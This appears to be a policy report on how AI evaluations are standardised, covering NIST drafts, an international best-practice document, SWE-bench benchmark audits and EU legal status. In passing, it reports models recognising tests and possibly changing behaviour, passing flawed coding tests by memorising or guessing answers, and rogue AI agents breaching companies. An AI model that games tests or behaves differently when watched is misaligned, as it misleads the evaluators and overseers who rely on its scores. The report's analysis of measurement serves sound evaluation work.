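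2. **Running the evaluation.** Its engineers design the protocol, write the code, run the test, track the results and look for bugs. They try to compare the models fairly, stay close to real use and control the cost. They also decide how far to adjust the set-up to get the best out of each model.
3. **Analysis and reporting.** They estimate the uncertainty, share the details and data, and claim no more than the test supports. If every question was in English, the result says little about residents who write in Polish.

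NIST marks some practices as "emerging", including releasing transcripts (full records of what a model did) and measuring worst-case behaviour. It asked commenters which others belong in this category. The label shows testers how settled the advice is, which the word "should" in a standard does not.

The draft focuses on what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers. They work less well when the task is subjective or changing, or when people take part in it. The council could use a benchmark to check whether a chatbot gives the correct income limit, but not whether worried residents understand the answer. NIST expects to write guidelines for other types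 of evaluation.

Anyone could comment on the draft during the 60 days to 31 March 2026. NIST does not seem to have published a final version, and when a group of governments built on the draft in July 2026, it still linked to the January text. Testers have been able to use the advice since January, but they don't know which parts NIST will keep.

### Fixed questions and the wider class they sample

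On 19 February 2026, NIST published the final version of AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report covers the statistics of benchmarks and distinguishes two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The council probably cares more about generalized accuracy, because residents will ask questions that are not in its test.

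Suppose the council's benchmark has 100 questions. The chatbot always answers 60 correctly, always gets 10 wrong, and answers the other 30 correctly half the time. Its expected accuracy is 75%. Let W be the average variance within a question, which comes from the chatbot's inconsistency, and B the variance between questions, which comes from some being harder than others. Here W = 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and B = 0.1125. If the council asks each of n questions k times, the approximate 95% margins are

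benchmark accuracy: ±1.96 × √(W/(nk))

generalized accuracy: ±1.96 × √((B + W/k)/n).

| | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±5.4 points | ±1.7 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±8.5 points | ±6.8 points |

The extra runs give the council a much better idea of how the chatbot does on these 100 questions, but only a slightly better idea of how it would do on others. The council would need more questions to bring the margin for generalized accuracy below about 6.6 points, however many runs it did.

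The difference can change the result of a comparison between models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On one of them, the science test GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model beat a rival on the benchmark without having good evidence that it was better at similar science questions.

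Keller and colleagues also recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields and estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It can give narrower margins for generalized accuracy and separates W from B, but it needs more assumptions. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. Their answers to each table question were more consistent than their answers to each logic question, but their scores varied more across the table questions.

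Neither method can correct for an unrepresentative benchmark. The margins for generalized accuracy assume that the questions resemble a random sample from the wider class, but benchmark authors usually pick them by hand. If the council's staff wrote questions only about common cases, the chatbot might do much worse on unusual ones than the margin suggests.

### What commenters wanted from AI 800-2

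In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents praised the draft's structure but wanted it to cover reliability as well as accuracy. They meant the AI system's reliability, whereas in NIST's TEVV outline the word refers to tests that give consistent results.

Two agents can each succeed 70% of the time on 100 tasks but differ in how predictably they fail. One might always fail the same 30 tasks, so its owner can give those to a person. The other might fail any task on any attempt, so its owner can't plan around the failures.

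The researchers divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can predict its own failures) and safety (how serious its failures are). They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and developers have released much stronger models since.

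They asked NIST to:

- make repeated runs a basic part of the protocol
- have testers reword the instructions and change the working conditions
- have testers record how confident the agent is
- recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average.

AI 800-3 already offers a partial answer, because its within-question variance, W, distinguishes between the two agents in the example. W is zero for the agent with fixed failures and 0.21 for the one with a 30% chance of failing each task. But variance in accuracy would not show whether a failure was a badly formatted answer or a deleted database. The main argument against the request is cost. The researchers ran each task five times, which a small testing company might not be able to afford with an expensive model, especially if it also had to reword every task.

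Eighteen civil society groups had a different concern. One of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), had tried out the draft by evaluating whether language models steer homebuyers towards particular areas because of race. NFHA says in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the most important decisions come at the beginning, when evaluators choose what to measure. A well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody set out to look for it.

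The groups wanted evaluators in areas such as housing, lending and employment to check whether a model treats people differently because of race or another protected characteristic, and whether its results harm some groups more than others. They also asked for benchmarks specific to these areas, more involvement of legal staff, monitoring after release, and human review. NFHA's trial supported the request for human review, because NFHA staff found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

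Some of these requests go beyond what AI 800-2 could do. The letter asks NIST to "require" several practices, but a voluntary document can only recommend them, and monitoring a system after release is different from running a benchmark. But AI 800-2 could easily include advice to consider discrimination when setting objectives, and NFHA's experience suggests that technical staff may not think to do so themselves.

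NIST's centre announced at the start that it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, and it does not seem to have replied publicly to either letter. Both are available because their authors posted them. By contrast, NIST told commenters on AI 200-2, its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, that it might release their comments.

### Measuring what people can do with AI

On 24 November 2026, NIST's centre released the first draft of SP 2400-801, which covers uplift, or how much AI improves what a person can do. The comment period runs for 90 days, until 22 February 2027, which is 30 days longer than the one for AI 800-2.

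Measuring uplift requires human participants as well as a model. Researchers might ask 100 novices to plan a laboratory procedure, and choose 50 at random to use an AI model while the others use only an internet search. If 30% of the AI group succeed and 20% of the search group do, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. The 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50),

or about 17 points, so the AI might have made no difference at all. The researchers would need just over 140 people in each group to reduce the margin to 10 points. By the time they had recruited them and scored their work, the developer might have released another model. Agreement on how to design such studies could be particularly useful, because a laboratory can't cheaply repeat one after finding a mistake.

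Question sets are quicker. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with NIST's centre. It contains 600 chemistry questions on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models and that the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Scale's research lead said the benchmark was meant partly to find out how much uplift a novice could get. But the score measures the quality of the answers, and only a study with people would show whether a novice could understand and use them.

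Scale also keeps the test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but this makes the test hard for other laboratories to check. A standards body that wanted to publish a complete test method would also have to choose between keeping the data private and making the test easy to check.

### A best practice document from ten members

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

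That month the members met in San Diego for workshops with researchers and companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the aim was to build consensus on best practice and identify open questions. Two months later, NIST (2026) wrote that the "preliminary consensus" reflected much of its centre's work, including AI 800-2, and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. AISI (2026) reported that the members completed their first best practice document around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, which industry leaders and civil society organisations also attended.

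The process took about seven months from the San Diego workshops. The network does not appear to have published a voting rule or held a public comment round, so it is hard to tell how the members settled disagreements or what influence the outsiders had.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Singapore's AI safety institute hosts it online. The document follows AI 800-2 closely on choosing and running benchmarks but gives more detail on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out abilities a model may not show by default.

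For elicitation, the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Testers explore with two to five questions, adjust the set-up on 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise they might inflate the score by finding prompts that work unusually well on the questions they report. The split makes the score less precise, however. With 200 questions, testers could use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. If the model then scored 70%, the margin for generalized accuracy would be about 13 points, compared with about 6 if all 200 could be used for the final test. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A tester with few questions would do well to tune on less than 70–80% of them.

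Other recommendations deal with mistakes that a tester could easily overlook:

- Different companies may run the same model with different capabilities, so testers should record which provider they used and compare early results with published scores.
- When another AI model marks the answers, testers should check a representative sample of its marks against human judgements.
- Testers should keep full logs and read some of them, because a model may have found the answers online or noticed that it was taking a test.
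- They should record whether the safeguards were on and explain the choice.

The network leaves out much of what matters most for frontier models. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the exclusions, which include AI agents, red teaming, human uplift, models' behavioural tendencies, the interpretation of results and the creation of new tests. The narrow scope probably helped the network agree quickly. The text also leaves open which steps to prioritise when money is short and whether a cheaper version of an evaluation still counts as good practice, both of which matter to small evaluators.

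The network refers readers elsewhere for several excluded subjects. Its suggestions for agents include METR's example protocol and the Princeton researchers' paper on reliability, so their work has at least reached the network's readers, whatever NIST decides. Canada's innovation department, ISED, has since supplied some of the missing advice on reporting. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out general disclosure principles for developers, government agencies and independent testers.

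### Advice from the people who build the tests

A company doesn't need anyone's permission to fill another of the network's gaps, on how to create a test. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from the AI security company Irregular, recommends that each task have a known solution and, ideally, no easier one. For example, a task meant to test whether a model can break an encryption scheme would be misleading if the password was also in an unprotected file.

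Irregular also advises testers to use tasks that are not in the model's training data, or to disguise old ones thoroughly. As a rule of thumb, recognising the connection between the original and disguised tasks should be harder than solving the task. The company admits that this is difficult to judge. The guideline would fail the ISO and IEC rule that requirements must be verifiable, but an experienced tester may still find it useful.

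The drawback is that no one outside the company has to agree to the guidance. A business that sells evaluations has an interest in how its customers define a good one. Readers usually can't see what objections its staff raised or rejected.

### Who decides and who keeps the text current

| Text | Who decides | Comment from outsiders | Stage reached | Most specific content | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
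| AI 800-2 | NIST | 60 days, open to anyone | Draft, January 2026 | Steps for planning, running and reporting benchmarks | Updates intended, no fixed date |
| AI 800-3 | NIST | By email after publication | Finished, February 2026 | Statistical methods | Related publications planned |
| SP 2400-801 | NIST | 90 days, open to anyone | Draft, November 2026 | Measurement of uplift | No fixed date |
| Network document | Ten members | Workshops and meetings | Finished, July 2026 | Settings, division of questions, debugging | Other subjects possible, no fixed review |
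| Irregular's advice | The company | At its discretion | Published | Design of individual tasks | At its discretion |

These publishers can move much faster than SC 42 and can respond to events. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. No ISO procedure could start and finish that quickly, although the White House may have begun its work before the breaches.

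But the same freedom lets a publisher leave a text unfinished. ISO committees work to a time limit and must later review what they publish, but NIST has no comparable deadline for AI 800-2. A change of government policy could also shift NIST's priorities. Its centre was the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and has since changed its name twice. The centre's guidance has continued through the latest change, but a company that builds its testing process around AI 800-2 has no assurance that NIST will keep the document up to date.

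### Replacing, feeding or competing with standards

Guidance can already take the place of a standard for someone who needs to choose a model this month. NIST's centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, select and interpret benchmarks. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the two also plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Buyers could use these without waiting for SC 42. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that some of NIST's voluntary security publications have become requirements for government contractors.

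Guidance is a weaker substitute when a customer wants proof of conformity. AI 800-2 has no requirements for an auditor to check. If two testing companies both say they followed it, one may have run each task five times and released its transcripts while the other did neither.

Text and ideas can move in both directions between guidance and standards. AI 800-2 takes its definition of robustness from an ISO/IEC technical specification, and the network took much of its approach from AI 800-2. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes one consortium group that will look for gaps in evaluation methods and another that is working on the TEVV zero draft. The consortium could therefore carry lessons from the guidance into a formal proposal. It is too early to know whether SC 42 would accept them.

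The texts conflict most obviously in their terminology. AI 800-2 uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls "capability elicitation". NIST's TEVV outline uses "evaluation" broadly enough to include interviews with staff. The network uses it for a set of tasks presented to a model, which it acknowledges others call a benchmark. If a contract asked for three evaluations of a chatbot, the supplier could satisfy the network's definition by running three sets of questions, even though the customer expected three separate investigations.

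## What should such a document fix, and how can the rest be revised?

Detailed advice on running a test helps people more than general principles do, but it goes out of date sooner. A committee that turned AI 800-2 or the network's document into a Technical Specification would have to decide which parts to make requirements and which to leave open. Some researchers think it is too early to fix much.

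### The case for waiting

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that standardisation depends on stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. AI testing has few such methods. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a test standard also has to define how much results may vary between laboratories.

A committee that fixes a method in a standard may choose a poor one. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness testing under the EU's AI Act, warns that static standards could steer people towards obsolete methods. Even new methods can be doubtful. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks as evidence that many do not demonstrably measure what their makers claim. According to *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), this problem often arises because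 evaluators begin testing before they have defined what they are testing.

A standards body could also give a weak test more authority than it deserves. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments already describe evaluations in the language of standards, and that this language suggests a consensus and expertise that may be missing. If ISO named a weak benchmark in a TS, customers might trust it even more, and many would not know that a TS is provisional.

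Finally, a shared test gives developers a reason to work on passing it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI. Research may also become narrower. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Koch and Peterson's argument that when scientists need record scores to publish in prestigious venues, improving a proven method is safer than trying a new one. However, these problems arose without a formal standard, so it is hard to know how much a standard would worsen them.

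### The case for common methods

If every laboratory uses its own method, nobody can compare the results. Most evaluation research tests particular models on particular benchmarks, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a shared theory of measurement so that findings can build on each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also recommends consistent testing protocols across models. Auditors have a more immediate need for a shared standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing partly as evaluation against relevant standards. Without an agreed standard, each auditor chooses the criteria, and a developer can look for an auditor whose criteria are easy to meet.

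A provisional text can also help reveal mistakes and omissions. In August 2025, researchers published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a list of what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological misuse. They called it a standard, although no standards body had approved it. Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used the list to compare OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a common list, a reader might not notice that a report had left something out.

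Other fields have testing standards that do not depend on any one test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) recommends the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* as a model. Under these standards, test developers should define what they are measuring, validate the test for the people who will take it, administer it consistently and deal with bias. The standards date from 2014, and researchers still found them useful eleven years later.

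The two sides disagree less than they seem to. People who want to wait mostly object to fixed tests and procedures, while those who want standards now mostly want common terms, better reporting and evidence of validity. But a compromise is hard to write because specific requirements soon need revision and abstract ones such as "state-of-the-art" give little guidance, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out.

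### What happened to SWE-bench

OpenAI's experience with two coding benchmarks is a practical test of these arguments. In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of a fault in open-source software and changes the code to fix it. It passes if the new code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark from an older one in August 2024, keeping 500 of 1,699 problems after three experts had independently reviewed each one. Developers then widely used the scores to show progress.

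In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting these scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the description did not mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a model could fix the fault, give the function another name and fail.
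- In 26, the tests also checked for features that were not in the description.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If models need inside knowledge to pass them, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

Models had also apparently seen some of the problems in training. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the problems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some of them. A higher score could therefore reflect better recall of the problems as well as better programming.

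OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers put the number at 249.

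The faults in SWE-bench Pro could raise scores as well as lower them. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers considered the main fault to be tests so weak that incomplete work passed. A model that passed all of these tasks and every sound one would score only about 75%. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or remembering the answers.

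OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But it had created SWE-bench Verified, so the audit made its own work look worse. Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page "SWE-bench Verified".

### If a specification had named them

A TS published in late 2025 that required a score on SWE-bench Verified would have needed an amendment within months. ISO and IEC could not have issued a correction, because the faults were in the benchmark, not the TS. If the committee had begun replacing the benchmark with SWE-bench Pro in March 2026, it might have finished around the time OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. A TS that named SWE-bench Pro from the start would have lasted only a few months longer. Until the requirement was amended, a developer would have had to publish a score it considered misleading or give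 up its claim of conformity.

A TS that only required an audit of the tests would have outlasted both benchmarks, but it might not have caught the faults. If it had required only that experts review every problem, SWE-bench Verified would have conformed, because three experts had already done so in 2024.

A more useful requirement would specify when to repeat the audit, for example when scores stop rising, and would also cover tasks that models pass. OpenAI's February audit examined only problems that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient. The July audit found both kinds.

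A limit on the share of faulty tasks would be harder to set. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro put the share at 27.4% and 34.1%, so with a limit of 30% the benchmark would have passed one review and failed the other. The committee could instead require testers to publish the share and explain how they found it.

Audits like these also take a lot of work. The February audit needed at least 828 individual reviews, and the engineers who examined the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro carried out 1,430. A small laboratory could not do this for every benchmark it used. It would make more sense for one organisation to audit a benchmark and share the results.

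### Which parts last

| Part of the method | Could go in fixed text | Should be easy to change |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | General terms of measurement, such as validity | Names for new attacks and kinds of system |
| Reporting | Objective, model version, set-up and number of runs | Layout of the template |
| Uncertainty | Duty to give a margin and explain what it covers | Choice of statistical model |
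| Contamination | Duty to check and report | Ways of checking |
| Benchmarks | Rules for choosing, auditing and retiring them | Names and versions |
| Elicitation | Duty to state its aim and record the settings | Prompts, tools and number of attempts |
| Thresholds | Duty to justify any threshold | The numbers |

**Terms** can change. In 2025 NIST renamed a class of attacks on AI from "abuse" to "misuse", according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. NIST also widened the class to include jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions), so a 2024 count of "abuse" attacks is not comparable with a later count of "misuse" attacks. Terms can also change for political reasons. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with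 "super intelligence" in official communications. New technology adds terms as well, such as "AI agent", which *Standardizing Intelligence* (2025) cites as an addition to the ISO/IEC vocabulary. General terms such as validity and reliability have changed less, because they describe measurement rather than a particular technology.

There is more agreement on **reporting**. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's ten members agreed at the end of 2025 that evaluators should state their objective before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. The participants could not agree on how flexible report templates should be. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers one of several competing templates, and its reference list includes two more. A committee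 could require the information now and let people choose the layout.

Both the network and the Frontier Model Forum want evaluators to account for statistical uncertainty, so governments and developers agree on this. AI 800-3's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy should also remain relevant however capable models become, but the choice of statistical model is less settled.

The SWE-bench cases are good evidence for requiring **contamination** checks, but a committee should not prescribe one technique. OpenAI's check used one model to question others, which would have worked much less well a few years earlier. NIST is instead trying a testbed with sequestered data that developers cannot train on, though this has the same drawback as Scale AI's private questions. A rule that dealt only with contamination would also miss new threats to validity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus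 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some models can recognise a test and may change their behaviour.

A benchmark named in a standards document can stop being useful even when experts expect it to last. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommended a portfolio of tests that saturate at different rates, such as FrontierMath, which was designed to resist saturation for much longer than ordinary benchmarks. Five months later, Epoch declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. A portfolio is still sensible, but a committee would need to be able to replace any test in it.

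The network agrees that evaluators should decide whether **elicitation** is meant to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, but it has not settled the order of priorities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that no procedure can be final because a test shows only the minimum a model can do, and better prompts or tools might reveal more. If a committee fixed the prompts for ten years, scores would be easier to compare but might increasingly understate what models could do.

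**Thresholds** are the least ready to be standardised. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how far capability assessments can inform decisions about risk as an open question, and finds no consensus on how to keep those assessments valid and reproducible as systems improve. A threshold also depends on the underlying test. Suppose a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model that scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified. If models that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, even a very capable one would not have reached the threshold, while a weaker model that had memorised the answers might have.

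### Annexes and profiles

Putting the changing parts in an annex is the simplest way to separate them, but it doesn't make the document much quicker to revise. The main text of a TS could require testers to choose a benchmark from the annex, so the committee could update the list without rewriting the rest. Each update would still need a ballot and count towards the limit on amendments, like any other change.

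It may be better to publish the parts that change separately. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes a general standard with common terms and principles, linked to more detailed standards for particular fields. It also proposes a repository of recommended practices where people could suggest new methods and report their experience.

Cybersecurity already has a similar arrangement. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework groups the results an organisation should achieve under a few broad functions. When NIST revised it in 2024, it kept the original five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and added "govern", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026). NIST then used the six functions to organise its new incident response guidance.

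In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies the framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a table for each function, with AI-specific advice and a priority from 1 to 3 for each intended result. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the profile adds to the framework without replacing it. An organisation that already plans its security around the six functions can therefore add the AI advice without starting again. The draft shows that the framework can accommodate a new subject, but not yet that the AI advice works.

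A standard for AI evaluation could follow the same pattern, with the more stable requirements from the table above in the core. A profile for coding tests would specify the benchmarks and the number of attempts. As with the profiles in NIST's draft AI 300-1, a weakness is that a developer could pick an easy profile.

### Registries and databases

A register would be a good place for shared audit results. When a document includes registration provisions, ISO and IEC require a registration authority, an organisation that keeps the register. The standard could set the conditions for listing a benchmark. Each entry might give the benchmark's version, the date of its last audit, the share of faulty tasks and any evidence of contamination. Testers could check the entry before choosing the benchmark. The authority would have considerable influence over which tests people used, so the conditions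 should allow developers and outside researchers to challenge its decisions.

A committee can keep more control by publishing its standard as a database. Annex R of the 2026 rulebook allows this for any type of document except an IWA. A database has no stability period, and the committee reviews it continuously. The committee considers requests to add, change or withdraw individual entries instead of amending a whole document. Experts appointed by at least five P-members handle the requests and act as delegates of their countries.

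The normal timetable for a request is:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 4 weeks |
| Comments | 8 weeks |
| Revision after comments | Up to 4 weeks |
| Vote | 6 weeks |
| Report on the vote | Up to 4 weeks |
| Publication | Up to 2 weeks |
| Total | Up to 28 weeks |

This is still slow for a faulty benchmark. If someone had asked under these rules to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro on the day of OpenAI's announcement in February 2026, the change could have taken until 7 September. The vote would have run from mid-June to late July, so countries might have approved SWE-bench Pro just before or after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Editorial changes can skip the vote, but a change that affects how people use an entry is not editorial.

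The vote also requires the same majorities as a full standard. A committee that agreed on a new text could probably revise an entire TS in about the same time. The main advantage of a database is that the committee can change one entry repeatedly without reopening the others or reaching a limit on amendments. Setting up the database takes longer because the committee has to define its structure, put the proposal to a worldwide enquiry vote and get the technical management board's approval. That effort may be worthwhile for a vocabulary or a long list of methods, but not for three benchmarks.

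### Dated editions

NIST revises its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems through dated editions. The first appeared in January 2024 and the second in March 2025. A draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. Its number, SP 2400-102 E2026, includes the year, so a contract can specify which edition applies.

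NIST also deals with small errors between editions. In April 2025 it replaced the PDF of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) to update the contributors' affiliations and improve the descriptions of figures. In June it recorded another error to correct later, so readers can learn of the mistake before the next edition is ready.

The 2025 edition introduced an index that lets readers cite individual attacks and defences. According to Vassilev, one of the NIST researchers responsible for the taxonomy, the index should also help companies build products that check compliance. A customer could ask a supplier to test for one attack without citing a whole chapter.

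Dated editions are easier to organise than a database, but they do not guarantee regular updates. The second edition came 14 months after the first, and the draft of the third came 20 months after the second. NIST first published its information security handbook in 2006 and did not issue a draft of the first revision until October 2026.

### The price of frequent versions

Each new version can make old results hard to compare with new ones. Consider a model that has a 25% chance of solving any task in a single attempt. If a new version allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any one succeeds, the expected score is

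1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%.

The model's score has risen from 25% to 94% even though the model has not improved. A customer who compared this score with a rival's score under the old version would be badly misled.

*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) proposes that anyone who revises an evaluation should record when and why they changed it, who took part, and which earlier results remain comparable. They should also keep the old results where necessary, so that others can check whether somebody changed the rules to protect a favourable score. For the same reason, a standard should require every score to include the version of the test.

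Assessors could also run a few reference models under both versions to estimate how much of a difference in scores comes from the rules. The effect may vary by model. For example, the ten attempts above would make a large difference for a model that sometimes succeeds and none for one that always fails.

More versions also mean more work. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* warns that repeated full evaluation can be prohibitively expensive. For example, a laboratory that needs three working days to assess each of 12 models would spend 144 days a year retesting them all for quarterly versions, compared with 36 for a yearly version. If it retested only three reference models each time, quarterly versions would also take 36 days a year. The other nine could keep their old results, clearly marked with the version used, until their developers changed the models or a serious fault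 came to light.

Yearly profiles seem a reasonable compromise for most benchmarks and elicitation settings. They would stay fairly up to date and give assessors and customers time to adjust. The core text could change much less often. The publisher should not have to wait for the next profile to flag a faulty benchmark. It could post a warning as soon as an audit confirmed the faults, without making every laboratory repeat its tests.

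## Do these documents count in law?

Even a well-designed core text with yearly profiles would be voluntary, because no document from a standards body is binding by itself. In the European Union, a document has its strongest legal effect only if it is a full standard that the European Commission requested and then cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. None of the quicker documents can meet that condition. US laws on frontier AI have no equivalent of this citation, so a document's legal effect there depends more on its wording and on which laws and contracts refer to it.

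### The presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications, and for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Many of the duties are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail behind the EU AI Act's requirements. Under *Article 40*, if a system or model conforms with a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still challenge a conforming system, but it has to show that the system breaks the law. Without the presumption, the provider has to show that its own methods satisfy the Act.

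The conditions for citation come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012). A document gives a presumption only if:

- CEN, CENELEC or ETSI has adopted it as a European Standard
- the Commission requested it to support EU legislation
- it satisfies the legal requirements that it aims to cover
- the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal.

A CEN TS fails the first condition. The regulation places it among "European standardisation deliverables", a category for technical specifications that are not European Standards. A CWA is at best in the same category. A TR may not qualify as a deliverable, because the regulation defines a technical specification as a document that prescribes technical requirements, and a TR has none. ISO and IEC are not European bodies, so TS 42119-2 gives no presumption either. A full International Standard would give one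 only if CEN or CENELEC adopted it as an EN in response to a Commission request.

In EU law, "technical specification" is a general term that includes European Standards, so a supplier who finds it in a regulation can't assume that it means a CEN TS.

The Commission may request a deliverable such as a technical specification (TS), but the AI Act gives the presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards. Only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide to adopt a document that the Commission requests, so a workshop whose participants approve their own text would struggle to supply one.

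Citation also lets public authorities check the text. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then refuse, restrict or withdraw the citation. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the court can interpret the standard. CWAs have no comparable public control, which is a good reason not to give them the same legal effect. The Commission's October 2026 proposal on interim documents could change the legal status of some quicker documents, but it is not yet law.

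### Common specifications and codes of practice

The Commission can write technical rules itself, called common specifications, but only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline or produced an inadequate text, and it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time. It adopts them through an implementing act, on which a committee of member states votes. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 41*, a provider that follows a common specification receives the same presumption as it would from a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission could copy a good test method from a TS into a common specification, but the presumption would then come from the common specification, not the TS. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that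 Commission officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering common specifications.

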